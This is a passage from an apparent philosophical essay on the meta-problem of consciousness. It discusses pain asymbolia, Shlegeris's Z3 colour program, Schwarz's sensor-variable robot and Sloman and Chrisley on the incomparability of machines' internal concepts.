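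Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients had no language disorder and did describe their experiences as pain. They suggest that patients who never do so may not have asymbolia. Excluding those patients makes it partly true by definition that asymbolics feel pain, but a few clear cases would be enough to show that people can feel pain without being bothered by it. Duval and Klein add that people given morphine often say their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Such reports are much more common than reports from asymbolics, though they come from people on a powerful drug.

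It is also unclear which parts of the brain make pain unpleasant. All six of Berthier and colleagues' patients had damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the researchers suggested that this cut the sensory areas off from the limbic system, which is involved in emotion. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man called Roger, who had lost 90% of his insula and nearly all of two other regions that researchers associate with the distress of pain. With his hand in water at 0 °C, he rated the pain at or near the top of the scale for both intensity and unpleasantness. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for healthy men. An infection had destroyed the tissue about 27 years before the study, so his brain may have adapted. But his case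 makes it unlikely that the insula is simply where the brain attaches badness to a pain token.

Other patients keep the reactions and lose the distress. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, reports that people who had a lobotomy for chronic pain said their pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them, while their automatic responses to harmful stimuli were intact and often exaggerated. Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020), in *Pain behavior without pain sensation*, describe four people whose epileptic seizures caused pain behavior but who reported no pain sensation. If any tendency to avoid a sensation were enough to make it seem bad, the lobotomy patients should still have found their pains bad. Bain thinks they may have, and that the operation removed only their anxiety. If they didn't find their pains bad, Drescher has to say that pain seems bad because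 of the value people give it when they plan, and that flinching contributes little or nothing.

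## A program written to call its colours ineffable

McDermott's robots and Drescher's Camcorder exist only on paper, so readers have to trust that such systems would report what their inventors expect. In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, a programmer, wrote a small Python program that answers questions about its colours. Muehlhauser (2017), in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*, described the program and the theories he had asked Shlegeris to build into it.

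Muehlhauser was responding to a common complaint that illusionism and similar theories are too sketchy to explain what people say about experience. He quotes Marinsek and Gazzaniga, who point out that it is much easier to call a magic trick an illusion than to explain how the magician did it. He hoped that programmers could extend a simple program step by step until critics struggled to name a feature of human consciousness that it lacked. He didn't think this first program came close to being a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters for its own sake).

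### Three stored colours

The user can type two kinds of command, one to tell the program that it has "experienced" a colour and one to ask it a question. Each colour is a whole number from 0 to 255, where 20 is red and 21 is very close to red. The numbers form a wheel, so 255 and 0 are neighbours. The program stores the colours in the order it receives them.

To answer a question, the program passes a list of axioms to its reporter, a theorem prover called Z3, which works out what follows from them. The axioms give the distances between the stored colours, as in Drescher's version with distances, but the numbers that represent the colours stay in memory, where Z3 can't read them. Another axiom states that each colour has some absolute value.

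Suppose someone enters the colours 20, 35 and 140. Z3 receives the distances between them, which are 15 for the first and second, 120 for the first and third, and 105 for the second and third. For any yes-or-no question, one can check whether the axioms allow each answer.

| Question | Do the axioms allow yes? | Do the axioms allow no? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first colour the same as the second? | No, because they are 15 apart | Yes | No |
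| Is the first colour more similar to the second than to the third? | Yes, because 15 is less than 120 | No | Yes |
| Is the first colour 20? | Yes, if the colours are 20, 35 and 140 | Yes, if the colours are 120, 135 and 240 | I don't know |

If the axioms allowed neither answer, they would contradict each other, and Z3 has a separate reply for that case.

The last question has no answer because adding 100 to every colour's value leaves all the distances the same. Z3 can't determine which list is in memory, however long it runs. Entering more colours wouldn't help, since their values could shift by 100 too.

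### Chalmers's explanation of why colours seem strange

The design follows an idea in Chalmers's paper *Consciousness and Cognition*. He wrote it in January 1990 but never published it because he wasn't happy with it, and he developed the idea further in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

In Chalmers's account, the eye reduces light to three quantities, which later stages of visual processing recode on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness scales. The parts of the brain that control speech can respond only to differences in the recoded pattern. They have no access to the original wavelengths or the neurons' firing rates, so a person asked how two patches differ can say only that one is red and the other is green. Chalmers argues that any being that perceives the world will be in this position, and that we should expect it to be baffled by its own consciousness.

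He adds that an experience seems stranger the more the brain has recoded the information behind it. Vision preserves shape very well, and shapes don't seem mysterious, whereas colours and tastes do. This goes beyond the claim that the processing is hidden. But shapes may instead seem ordinary because they have parts people can name, such as sides and corners, however much recoding has taken place. Shlegeris's program can't help decide between the two explanations, because it has no shapes to compare with its colours.

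In his later paper on the meta-problem, Chalmers breaks his earlier proposal into three steps. A system can't inspect the mechanisms behind its states. It therefore treats those states as something it knows directly, without further evidence. Finally, it represents them as simple qualities. The first step applies to Shlegeris's program, because Z3 can't access the stored numbers. But the program doesn't derive from this that colours are simple qualities. The closest it comes is the axiom about absolute values, which Shlegeris supplied.

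The 1990 paper also proposed that qualia are information, and concluded that even simple neural networks have them. Chalmers later called this part unsatisfactory. The program doesn't depend on it, because Chalmers meant his explanation of why people find consciousness strange to hold without it.

### Ignorance and ineffability

According to Muehlhauser, the program judges some aspects of its sensory data to be ineffable. This is a much stronger claim than "I don't know". A surveyor might measure three fence posts against one another but not against sea level. She would then know that the second stands 15 centimetres higher than the first, but not the altitude of either. She wouldn't call their altitudes ineffable, because somebody could tell her what they are.

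A programmer could also add axioms stating that the first colour is 20 and the second is 35, and Z3 could then deduce that the third is 140. But even with a neuroscientist's full description, the woman with the post box would probably still feel unable to say how red looks.

Z3 needs the axiom about absolute values to infer that a colour has a value of its own, because the distances between colours don't imply one. The axiom implies a fact about the first colour that goes beyond its relations to the others, which is close to what Dennett called intrinsicness. The barrier between Z3 and memory explains only why Z3 can't report what the value is. McDermott's colour robot needed a similar premise to get from judgements of similarity to a quality that all green things share.

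Chalmers suggests why evolution might have supplied such a premise. A brain that recorded how alike every two colours are would need 4,950 entries for 100 colours, whereas one that gave each colour its own value would need only 100 (or 300, if each colour needs three numbers). It is therefore more efficient for the brain to represent colours as having qualities of their own, even if nothing in the world has those qualities. In Shlegeris's program, though, this would explain only why the memory stores absolute values, not why Z3, which works with the distances, should also be given the premise that those values exist.

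That belief is also true, because the number 20 is in memory and Shlegeris could print it. The program is more like the hotel guest, who is right that her key card carries a code, so it doesn't illustrate the kind of mistaken belief that illusionists describe.

To report ineffability in the full sense, the program would have to conclude that nobody could ever supply the missing description. It might get there through the kind of mistake that the philosopher David Armstrong described when he compared introspection to a stage trick in which a cloth hides a woman's head. The audience doesn't see a head, so the woman looks headless. Similarly, someone who looks inward and finds no description of red might conclude that red can't be described. Chalmers objects that people don't usually reason this way. When one person's head blocks the view of another's, nobody thinks the second person is headless.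 So Armstrong's theory also has to explain why people make this mistake about their sensations.

Shlegeris considered Armstrong's idea but couldn't express it directly in Z3. Z3 works with first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some of the things in a domain but has no direct way to describe how the agent itself gets from one belief to another. The program therefore has the same gap as the divided wine-tasting machine.

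### Whether someone else's red is the same

The program also judges that an inverted spectrum is possible. Muehlhauser explains this by imagining that the agent has talked with others, who agree that red is more like orange than like blue but can't state the absolute values of their colours either. The actual program needs only the belief that other agents experience the same relations between colours as it does.

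Suppose the program's values for a tomato, an orange and a clear sky are 20, 35 and 140. Another agent's values could be exactly the same, or they could be 120, 135 and 240. In either case, both agents would agree that the tomato looks more like the orange than like the sky. If someone asks whether any two agents must have the same experience of a given hue, Z3 replies that both the statement and its denial are possible. (How many such changes would go unnoticed depends on the pattern of distances.)

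Z3 returns the same result here as it did on whether the first colour was 20. It would return that result for anything the axioms didn't settle, such as whether another agent had seen more colours than the program had. The other agent could answer that question, so it isn't philosophically puzzling. People find the inverted spectrum puzzling partly because they think no conversation could reveal it. Shlegeris wanted the program to prove that two systems couldn't find out whether their qualia matched, whatever they asked each other. First-order logic can't express this, but he believes modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary, could.

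Shlegeris thinks most people casually assume that everyone else sees colours as they do, until somebody explains the inverted spectrum and they realise their beliefs are consistent with it. The program also skips this stage, because it uses first-order logic, in which an agent can't hold a belief by default and give it up in response to an argument. It starts with no opinion about other agents' colours, so it can't be surprised to learn that they might be different.

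The judgement about other agents also depends on the axiom about absolute values. If colours were defined only by their relations to one another, two agents with the same relations could not differ in their colours. The axiom allows their values to differ, and the barrier keeps each agent from finding out whether they do.

### Why it can't be wrong about its experience

Tye's narrow definition of qualia includes the idea that people can't be mistaken about them. The program similarly concludes that an agent can be wrong about the world but not about what it has experienced. Muehlhauser took the reasoning behind this from the philosopher François Kammerer, as summarised by another philosopher, Keith Frankish.

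Kammerer suggests that people are born with a simple theory of perception. According to this theory, people learn about the world through experiences, which determine how the world appears to them. An experience is an illusion if it affects someone as a correct experience would, but what she seems to perceive isn't there. A traveller who sees a mirage, for instance, is affected as if she were looking at a lake, but there is no lake.

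Suppose a man has only the illusion of a headache. By the same definition, he doesn't have a headache but is affected just as he would be if he were correctly experiencing one. Being affected in that way includes having a headache, so he would both have a headache and not have one, which is impossible.

Let *A*(*x*) mean that someone is affected as in a correct experience of *x*. An illusion of *x* is then

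*A*(*x*) and not *x*

This is consistent for a lake, because people can be affected in that way when no lake is present. But for an experience *e*, the theory adds that *A*(*e*) implies *e*. An illusion of *e* would therefore require both *e* and not *e*, so a theorem prover can rule it out.

This result doesn't depend on opacity. If Shlegeris gave Z3 access to every stored number, it could report exactly which colours it had seen but would still conclude that it couldn't be wrong about its experiences. So a token account can explain ineffability without explaining why people feel certain about their sensations.

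Chalmers agrees that people sometimes argue against illusionism in this way, but he thinks it is easy to define illusions so that the contradiction disappears. For example, one could say that a man has an illusion of pain if he judges that he is in pain and he isn't. That may be hard to believe, but it isn't contradictory. Chalmers also points out that people are just as unwilling to accept that they have no conscious experiences. That claim doesn't involve illusions, so their resistance to it can't come from how illusions are defined.

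It is also unclear whether the program's judgement is mistaken, as an illusionist would want it to be. Muehlhauser acknowledges this, and says that he and Shlegeris decided not to do the extra work needed to make it clearly mistaken. If a fault changed the stored 20 to 148, Z3 would conclude that the first colour was more similar to the third, now 8 away, than to the second, 113 away. The program would be wrong about the colours it had seen, and would still deny that such a mistake was possible. A critic could reply that this is only an error of memory, like one Dennett's coffee tasters might make. The program offers no way to settle the matter, because for it, experiencing a colour is little more than storing a number.

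### McDermott's warning about names

Words such as "experience" and "agent" make the program sound more like a person than its workings justify. McDermott had warned AI researchers about this decades earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), where he criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then assuming that those parts understood something. He suggested that a programmer should instead call the main loop G0034, the kind of name `gensym` produces, and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some of the work of understanding.

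Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, lists examples for testing moral intuitions. One very simple example is a short program that keeps adding to a variable called `my_pain`. If the variable is renamed `G0034`, the program just counts upwards, and nothing about it suggests pain.

The answers Shlegeris's program gives about colour don't depend on the names of its terms. If we replace "experience" with G0034 and "colour" with G0035 throughout, the program can still tell whether two G0035s are the same and judge which are more alike. It still can't determine the value of any of them, and it can still leave open whether another agent's values match its own. These answers have the same structure as some of the things people say about colour.

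After the renaming, nothing shows that the answers are about colour or experience. The numbers could just as well stand for musical pitches or houses around a circular road. A person connects red with many other things, such as ripe fruit, blushing and stopping at traffic lights, whereas a colour in this program affects only the replies to questions about colours. McDermott's robot in the burning building passes his test more easily, because its heat label would still interrupt its search and send it towards the exit even if somebody renamed it G0034.

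Removing the names can't show that a system has no experiences. A neuroscientist could describe a person's visual system using only meaningless labels, and many readers would fail to recognise it as vision, but the person would still see. The test does prevent a programmer from using the names as evidence that the system has experiences.

An earlier program by the writer Brian Tomasik has a character called Hardy who looks at objects and reports their colours. In the code that Open Philanthropy reproduces, the program converts a wavelength into a binary number, which it calls a neural pattern. It then looks up the word that Tomasik stored in advance for that number and prints a report of the colour. Tomasik explains on his website, Reducing Suffering, that people call their qualia ineffable because their brains can't analyse these basic codes any further, and that the program also can't reflect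 on its lower-level processing.

Hardy can't analyse colours because Tomasik left out the code for it, and his colour words come from a table that Tomasik filled in. Shlegeris's program instead uses Z3 to derive its answers, and its judgements of similarity change if someone enters different colours. But Shlegeris wrote the axioms, and the answers about absolute values, other agents' colours and mistaken experiences would be the same for almost any colours entered. For those three judgements, the program mainly shows that the conclusions follow from the axioms, and it doesn't show that a system would come to believe the axioms by itself.

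### Why the project stopped

Muehlhauser and Shlegeris decided not to continue. The program needed a large amount of code just to work with the theorem prover Z3, and they learned nothing about consciousness from this code. Shlegeris found that Z3 often couldn't prove what he wanted unless he expressed it in a very specific way. He explains that Z3 is good at complicated problems in simple logics, but this project's problems were simple and needed complicated logics.

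He thought other logics might help with parts of the work, such as default logic, in which an agent holds a belief until it learns of an exception, and fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. But he doubted they would get much closer to human thinking, which he regards as a collection of sometimes faulty rules of thumb on top of something like reasoning about probabilities.

Muehlhauser had guessed that turning a theory into code would, in about 20% of cases, expose a hidden incoherence in the theory or reveal a much simpler mechanism that explained just as much. He lowered that estimate after trying a few theories. He also thought the project needed specialists who knew the philosophical literature better than he and Shlegeris did.

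The larger ambition came to seem impractical to Muehlhauser as well. Three or even five mechanisms wouldn't make anyone doubt that human consciousness involves something more. Ten might be more persuasive, but hardly anyone would read an explanation long enough to cover them all. He still wanted others to make a more serious attempt, and said that Open Philanthropy would consider funding the right team.

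The project may have been more informative than Shlegeris suggests, because a programmer has to specify ideas that a written theory can easily pass over. Two of the ideas he couldn't express were Armstrong's step from not perceiving something to perceiving its absence, and the claim that no exchange of questions could reveal an inverted spectrum. Both concern the limits of what an agent can find out, and people rely on similar ideas when they call a sensation ineffable or private.

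Chalmers, writing a year later, knew of no other attempt to build a computational model of this kind. He thought the program had obvious limitations but suggested a research programme. If researchers could build a system on well-motivated principles whose reports closely matched human ones, its mechanisms would be a candidate solution to the meta-problem.

### Reports that nobody supplied

A more convincing program might still not be conscious. Muehlhauser also wanted to test the suspicion that a fairly simple program would satisfy many theories of consciousness. Rey argued in 1983 that a computer could have a formal language, rules for reasoning and making decisions, preferences, and connections to sensors and outputs. He thought such a machine might count as thinking but surely not as conscious. Chalmers draws a related lesson for proposals to test whether machines are conscious by whether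 they seem puzzled by consciousness. Shlegeris's program reproduces some of what people say about their experience, yet most people would deny that it is conscious.

A system that arrived at such reports without people supplying them, or the beliefs behind them, would be more impressive. No system has been shown to do this. Chalmers, in *The Language of Mind*, suspects that an AI that can model itself will naturally come to model itself as conscious, but this is a prediction. Language models can talk fluently about indescribable sensations, but they learn from human writing in which people do the same, and further training can teach them to deny having any. A fair test would start with a model whose training text contained no talk of experience. Researchers would then give it some access to its own internal states and see whether it began to report that it couldn't describe them. Preparing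 the text would be difficult, because even ordinary words such as "looks", "hurts" and "delicious" reflect some of what people believe about their sensations. Children also learn these words from adults, but at some point people must have begun to talk about their sensations without copying anyone.

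## Schwarz's agent that reasons from sensor variables

Shlegeris had to supply the premise that each colour has its own value. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz offers a reason why a perceiving agent might have such a premise without being given it. In *Imaginary Foundations* (2018), he argues that an agent with unreliable senses can learn better with an extra set of internal tokens, and that such an agent would probably find its own experience mysterious. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (2019) presents the idea again without most of the probability theory.

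### What an agent can be certain of

Suppose a robot enters a room whose walls are either green or blue, and considers the two colours equally likely. Its camera sends either 3 volts or 5 volts down a wire. Green walls produce 3 volts nine times in ten, and blue walls produce 5 volts nine times in ten. The camera now sends 3 volts. Out of 100 such rooms, 45 of the 50 green ones would produce 3 volts, but only 5 of the 50 blue ones would. So the robot should be 90% confident that the walls are green.

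It is surprisingly hard to say what the robot has learned. The standard rule for revising probabilities is conditionalisation. When an agent learns that *E* is true, it rules out every possibility in which *E* is false and scales up the rest until they add up to 100%. For any statement *A*,

*P*new(*A*) = *P*old(*A* and *E*) / *P*old(*E*)

This makes the agent certain of *E*. If *E* is "the walls are green", the robot becomes 100% confident that they are, even though its camera errs one time in ten. It also can't change its mind later, because conditionalisation never lowers a probability of 100%. A more cautious statement about the room doesn't help much, because it could still be false. When Schwarz looks out of his window and sees rain, for example, a film crew could be spraying the street, or someone could have replaced the window with a screen.

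The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that doesn't require certainty. Suppose the robot believes that 80% of green rooms and 20% of blue rooms have a charging point. If a glance at the walls makes it 90% confident that they are green, its confidence in finding a charging point should be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Jeffrey's rule spreads a change in one belief to the others, but it doesn't determine the 90% itself. Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty, now known as the input problem, in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. A designer can't simply make the 3-volt signal set the probability of green to 90%. If a reliable builder has told the robot that the walls are almost certainly blue, it starts with only 1% for green, and the same signal should raise that to about 8%.

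How much a new signal should change the robot's confidence also depends on earlier signals. If a second camera with independent errors also indicates green, the robot's confidence should rise from 90% to about 99%. But if the robot looks again with the first camera, from the same place and in the same light, the camera will probably repeat any error, so the robot's confidence should hardly change. To treat the two cases differently, the robot needs a record of which signals it has already received, and its beliefs about the walls don't include one.

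### A proposition for each signal

Schwarz gives the agent one new proposition for each possible signal and makes it certain of that proposition whenever the signal arrives. The new propositions don't have to describe the signals and can be "bare tags", such as A and B. If the robot instead conditionalised on the signal itself, with *E* as "3 volts have arrived", it would need beliefs about its own wiring just to find green rooms, and an animal would need beliefs about its neurons.

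With tag A for 3 volts and tag B for 5 volts, the robot starts with these probabilities:

| | Tag A | Tag B |
|---|---|---|
| Green walls | 45% | 5% |
| Blue walls | 5% | 45% |

When 3 volts arrive, the robot becomes certain of A and rules out everything in the second column. The first column adds up to 50%, so the robot doubles each figure in it and ends up with 90% for green and 10% for blue. It has used ordinary conditionalisation without becoming certain of anything about the walls.

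A sensor variable is the part of the robot's model that takes the value A or B. Schwarz calls propositions about its value imaginary and ordinary propositions about the world real, by analogy with imaginary and real numbers. On his view, the probabilities of imaginary propositions encode how the robot would revise its beliefs, but the propositions themselves don't describe the walls, the wiring or anything else. Because "green and A" has a higher probability than "blue and A", the robot will favour green after it receives the signal for A.

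The voltage causes the tag, but the robot's beliefs don't have to include this fact. If an engineer installed a camera that sends 2 volts where the old one sent 3, she would have to change the circuit that turns voltages into tags, but not the robot's probabilities.

These tags are much like gensyms, except that they take part in the robot's reasoning about the world. In Drescher's account, the Camcorder doesn't receive the details of the nerve activity behind G1. In Schwarz's, leaving out the details saves the robot from representing its own circuits. And because A doesn't *mean* that the walls are green, the robot can lower the probability that A indicates green walls if it discovers a green lamp on the ceiling. Only the first of these advantages depends on opacity, since a robot with a full physical description of each signal could still revise its views about what the signals indicate.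 Schwarz accepts that such a design is possible but considers it very inefficient.

Schwarz imagines an eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light. The number of possible patterns is a 1 followed by a million zeros, so no brain could store what each one implies about the world. He suggests that the senses first summarise their input as edges, movements, shapes and colours, and that the sensor variables record this summary. Colours then have positions in a space, with some closer together than others, so they can be more or less similar in a way that bare tags cannot.

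Schwarz also suggests that brains reuse these features to represent outside objects, because this helps them get quickly from a sensory signal to a belief about the world. The robot would then represent the walls themselves as having the colour that goes with A. This would help explain why green seems to be spread over a surface, as McDermott's robot believed of the figures in the painting.

### Why physics seems to leave something out

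Suppose the robot learns to speak and theorises about its own perception. Whenever it looks at something, it immediately assigns a probability of 100% to one imaginary proposition, on which all its conclusions about the walls depend. It will therefore be inclined to say that it knows one kind of fact directly and everything else less securely.

People seem to have the same kind of certainty. Schwarz asks readers to imagine skiing, with snowy slopes ahead and an icy wind in their faces. Someone who is sitting and reading can completely rule out that she is having this experience now. If experiences are brain states, she seems to be ruling out a certain brain state, although she may know nothing about brains. David Lewis thought that a physicalist had to reject this kind of certainty, because it would make discoveries about the brain too easy. On Schwarz's account, she can rule out the skiing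 experience without learning anything about her brain, because the imaginary propositions that go with it are incompatible with the ones her present experience has made certain, just as A is incompatible with B.

Schwarz's robot is certain because conditionalisation needs a fixed starting point, whereas in Kammerer's explanation certainty follows from how people define an illusion. However, the ideal version of Schwarz's model makes the robot too certain. After it receives A, it always remains certain that it had A at that time. Dennett's coffee tasters can't be so sure how the coffee tasted six years ago. To match human beings, the model would need a memory that loses or changes old values.

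Suppose the robot learns all of physics, including a complete description of its own circuits. It can still ask whether it will have A when 3 volts arrive, because no physical description makes A certain under its probabilities. Schwarz applies this to Mary in her black-and-white room. Let *X* be the physical state that red things usually cause in people, and *I* the imaginary proposition that goes with it in Mary's brain. In her room she may know that she will be in state *X* tomorrow and still be unsure whether *I* will be true. If someone then shows her a red chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of *I* but can't tell that she is in state *X*. All this could happen in a completely physical world.

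The robot also can't put A into other terms. It can say that leaves usually give it A, but this only mentions a cause. If someone proposes a physical description *D* as a translation, the robot will find that "*D* and not A" still has some probability. The same holds for every physical description, so the robot can conclude that none of them would be enough. It therefore has grounds of a sort for saying that no description is possible, unlike the divided wine-tasting machine, which merely lacked one.

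Whether the robot treats A as just a voltage depends on its initial probabilities. If an engineer set the probability of A given 3 volts, and of 3 volts given A, to exactly 100%, the robot would treat the two as equivalent and could say that A was just a voltage. Human brains probably don't have such a link built in, since our ancestors had no beliefs about nerve signals. This could explain why, even after reading the neuroscientist's printout, the woman with the post box would still feel unable to say how red looks. She could learn that the pattern and the look of red go together, but she would still treat them as two things that happen to coincide.

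Privacy follows if the robot assumes that other robots are built like itself. It will suppose that each of them has its own facts of this special kind, which no other robot can know directly. It may then wonder whether the others experience green as it does.

But something can be left open by physics without seeming like a quality. Schwarz compares imaginary propositions to beliefs about what time it is now. Someone could know the whole history of the universe, with dates, and still not know which moment is the present. Yet few people conclude that the present moment has an indescribable quality. Colours may differ because they are also used to represent objects. The robot both has A and represents the wall as having it.

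In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz says we can conceive of a world in which burning your fingers feels like seeing a red flower, but that it seems very strange. He also imagines a world in which everyone's experience runs two hours late, so that people eat breakfast while having the experience of being asleep. Bare tokens make the strangeness more puzzling, because if gensyms can be swapped without any effect, the red-flower world should seem as natural as the actual one. Schwarz explains the strangeness by noting that a robot can't learn anything from tag A unless it expects A to go with some conditions rather than others. The robot therefore treats strange pairings, such as blue walls with tag A, as possible but unlikely.

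This is an advantage over a gensym account, but it seems to explain too much. The robot's link between A and green can be as strong as its link between pain and injury, yet people find it much easier to imagine swapping red and green than swapping pain with the look of a flower. Pain's connection with avoidance may explain the difference, but sensor variables don't provide that connection.

A further problem is how people come to talk about any of this. Schwarz says that his model doesn't give people special introspective access to imaginary propositions, and that they needn't have words or concepts for them. But a speaker without access to the tags couldn't be puzzled by them. So Schwarz has to assume that the agent's general model of the world influences what it finds conceivable, and that the agent then draws conclusions from what it finds conceivable.

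*Two Problems for Non-Inferentialist Views of the Meta-Problem* (2020) criticises theories on which people's puzzlement about consciousness doesn't come from inference. It argues that these theories don't fit how people come to recognise the hard problem, and don't explain how people get from what they introspect to the concepts they use to state the problem. Schwarz can avoid part of this criticism because his robot reaches its opinions about physics by reasoning. But he says little about how the robot would acquire the concepts of experience and of the physical that this reasoning requires.

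### Whether Bob is in pain

Schwarz concludes that the special properties people attribute to their experiences don't exist, but seem to because of how brains process sensory input. He still thinks we are right to say that people feel pain.

Schwarz imagines a purely physical agent called Bob, who burns his fingers. The burn puts Bob's sensor variables in a certain state, and he says Q, a sentence his community has learned to use in that state. Schwarz thinks "I am feeling pain" works in roughly this way. Bob is following the rules of his language when he says Q, so it is correct to call what he says true. In a stricter sense, a sentence is true only if it represents the world accurately. Q doesn't represent the world at all, so in this sense it is neither true nor false.

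In a blog post with the same title as his 2019 paper, Schwarz compares this to non-cognitivism in ethics, the view that sentences such as "stealing is wrong" don't describe facts. He adds that an agent can't learn by conditionalisation if it gives every imaginary proposition a probability of zero on the grounds that nothing in the world makes it true. When the signal arrives, the agent would have to divide by *P*old(*E*), which is zero. So even an illusionist's brain has to give these propositions a probability above zero.

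A reader of the post asked why physical facts can't make sentences about pain true, as they make "there is a chair here" true. Schwarz replied that if one truth holds because of another, someone could in principle deduce the first from the second. A perfect reasoner could deduce that there is a chair from a complete physical description of the room, but couldn't deduce Q from a complete physical description of Bob. He admitted that this assumption is very controversial.

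Lycan rejects it because he holds that Mary's new inner word refers to a brain state, even though she could never have deduced this. If he is right, Q can also refer to Bob's brain state, and what Bob says is true even in the strict sense. Schwarz and Lycan could agree completely about the mechanism in Bob's head and still disagree about whether his pain is real, because they have different theories of what makes a sentence true.

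Schwarz wrote the 2019 paper for a journal issue on Chalmers's meta-problem. Chalmers (2020) responded to the 39 commentaries on his original article in *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?*. The position Chalmers took in the original article allows someone to accept Schwarz's whole account of why Bob says Q and still ask whether Bob's fingers hurt.

That position makes it seem lucky that people's reports of pain are right, if sensor variables would make them talk about pain whether or not anything hurt. Chalmers raised a problem of this kind. Pautz develops it in *Consciousness and Coincidence* (2020) and considers illusionism as one possible response. Schwarz avoids the problem because he denies that there are separate facts for the reports to match.

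### Do brains and machines need sensor variables?

Schwarz's argument that brains use this method rests mostly on its usefulness. Interpreting their senses well helps animals survive, so he expects evolution to have produced the method. He also cites research suggesting that nervous systems approximate conditionalisation. But a visual system could conditionalise internally and pass on only its conclusions. The imaginary propositions would then not reach the rest of the brain and could not cause puzzlement there.

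Schwarz suggests a compromise in two stages. The senses quickly produce a single best guess about the surroundings, and the rest of the brain then treats this guess as a signal rather than as the truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads at their ends still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Schwarz also mentions binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and people experience the two alternately, although neither picture changes. Conscious experience therefore doesn't simply follow the signals from the sense organs. He presents his suggestion about where consciousness comes in as speculation.

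The two-stage version is easier to believe, but it makes imaginary propositions less necessary. A robot with what McDermott calls introspective access could use an ordinary proposition about a machine as its evidence, such as "my vision system is reporting that the top line is longer." Schwarz can reply that most animals have no concept of a visual system. But people do, so he has to explain why learning about the visual system doesn't replace their older way of representing experience.

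According to Closer to Truth, the philosopher Andy Clark and two colleagues defend a related theory of the brain as a hierarchy of inferences. They argue that such a brain may come to treat some of its middle-level inferences as especially certain. Their account also explains why people feel sure of something between the raw signal and the outside world, without needing an extra kind of proposition.

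If all human brains used sensor variables, one might also expect everyone to find consciousness puzzling. Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, questions the common assumption that nearly everyone has these intuitions and gives them the same importance. Schwarz's theory allows some variation, because he thinks people can reject what their model of the world suggests, as he does. It would have more trouble explaining people to whom experience never seemed special.

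Schwarz mentions another solution to the input problem, a model by Hawthorne in which the inputs to Jeffrey's rule depend on earlier experiences as well as on current beliefs. Schwarz finds this unattractive because the agent's present beliefs and experience no longer determine what it should believe next. But the model would let the robot discount a second look at the same wall. The robot would still need a record of which signals were alike, and therefore something like tokens, though it wouldn't have to be certain of any proposition about them.

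Machines have used sensor variables for decades, and Schwarz took the idea from standard methods in AI. A robot that works out its position from uncertain readings typically has a fixed table of how likely each reading is in each place. It uses each reading to adjust its probabilities and can then discard the reading. The extra dimension appears only if the designer makes the readings part of what the robot has beliefs about. Schwarz proposes this so that the robot can learn what the readings indicate. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't need sensor variables and may have no separate store of beliefs to update.

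Such machines don't report ineffable sensations, but this isn't evidence against Schwarz, because they don't theorise about their perception. A better test would compare two robots with the same camera, knowledge of physics and ability to reason about themselves. One would receive bare tags, and the other a full physical description of each signal. Schwarz's explanation predicts that only the robot with bare tags would conclude that physics leaves something out. McDermott would expect the other to be puzzled too, because it still couldn't say how it tells a 1 from a 0.

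## Two machines that compare their sensations

Schwarz's robot ends up wondering whether other robots experience green as it does. Suppose two machines of the same design could ask each other. One sorts fruit at an orchard and the other at a market. Whenever either machine detected a new hue, its program called `gensym` and stored the new token beside the camera signal, in a table that the reporter can't read. Strawberries now produce G12 in the orchard machine and G31 in the market machine. People have taught both machines to say "red".

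The machines agree that strawberries match tomatoes and differ from limes, but they would agree about this whatever tokens they used. The orchard machine can also send the printed name G12, but the market machine can't use that name to retrieve the token.

People who call sensations private may mean several things. Tokens are *incommunicable* if nobody can pass them on in words. They are *incomparable* if it makes no sense to ask whether one machine's token is like another's. They are *hidden* if no outsider could find out. Opacity makes the tokens incommunicable, as the failed attempt to send G12 shows, but it doesn't make them hidden, because an engineer can open both machines and read the tables.

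Whether the two machines' tokens for red are alike depends on what the engineer compares. If she copied both tokens into one memory, `eq` would treat them as different objects. But it would also distinguish tokens from two exact duplicates, so by this standard no two machines could ever have the same red. If she compared the camera signals, they might differ slightly because one lens is older. If she compared what the tokens do, the two reds would be alike, since both come from strawberries and lead to the word "red". An idealised gensym has no properties apart from its identity, so two of them in different machines could be alike only in what they do.

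### Concepts that sort only one's own states

Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley argued in 2003 that some comparisons of this kind are nonsense. *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness* (Kvassay, 2019) sets out their argument from a software engineer's point of view. Sloman and Chrisley describe a system with three layers. One reacts to events, another considers things that aren't present, such as possible future actions, and a reflective layer monitors this thinking and redirects it when it gets stuck. They argue that such a system can develop its own concepts for sorting its internal states.

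Suppose the orchard machine develops a concept C in this way. C has meaning only through its relations to the machine's other concepts of this kind, which grew out of that machine's history. The machine's internal sensors apply C to its own states and can't classify the market machine's states. Sloman and Chrisley conclude that the orchard machine can't even sensibly wonder whether the market machine has experiences of type C, even if the two machines have the same design and identical histories. The word "red" doesn't have this problem when it describes the surface of a strawberry, because both machines learned it from things they could both observe.

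They compare the question to asking whether two locations in different moving frames of reference are the same. For example, a passenger puts a cup on a train table in London and finds it there when she reaches York. The cup is in the same place relative to the train but not relative to the ground. The question of whether it is *really* in the same place is grammatical but has no answer.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Sloman and Chrisley's, because the question about the cup has an answer once someone chooses a frame. They allow the orchard machine to ask the similar question of whether the market machine has an experience that falls under a concept related to the market machine as C is related to the orchard machine. An engineer could answer that, and for exact duplicates the answer would be yes.

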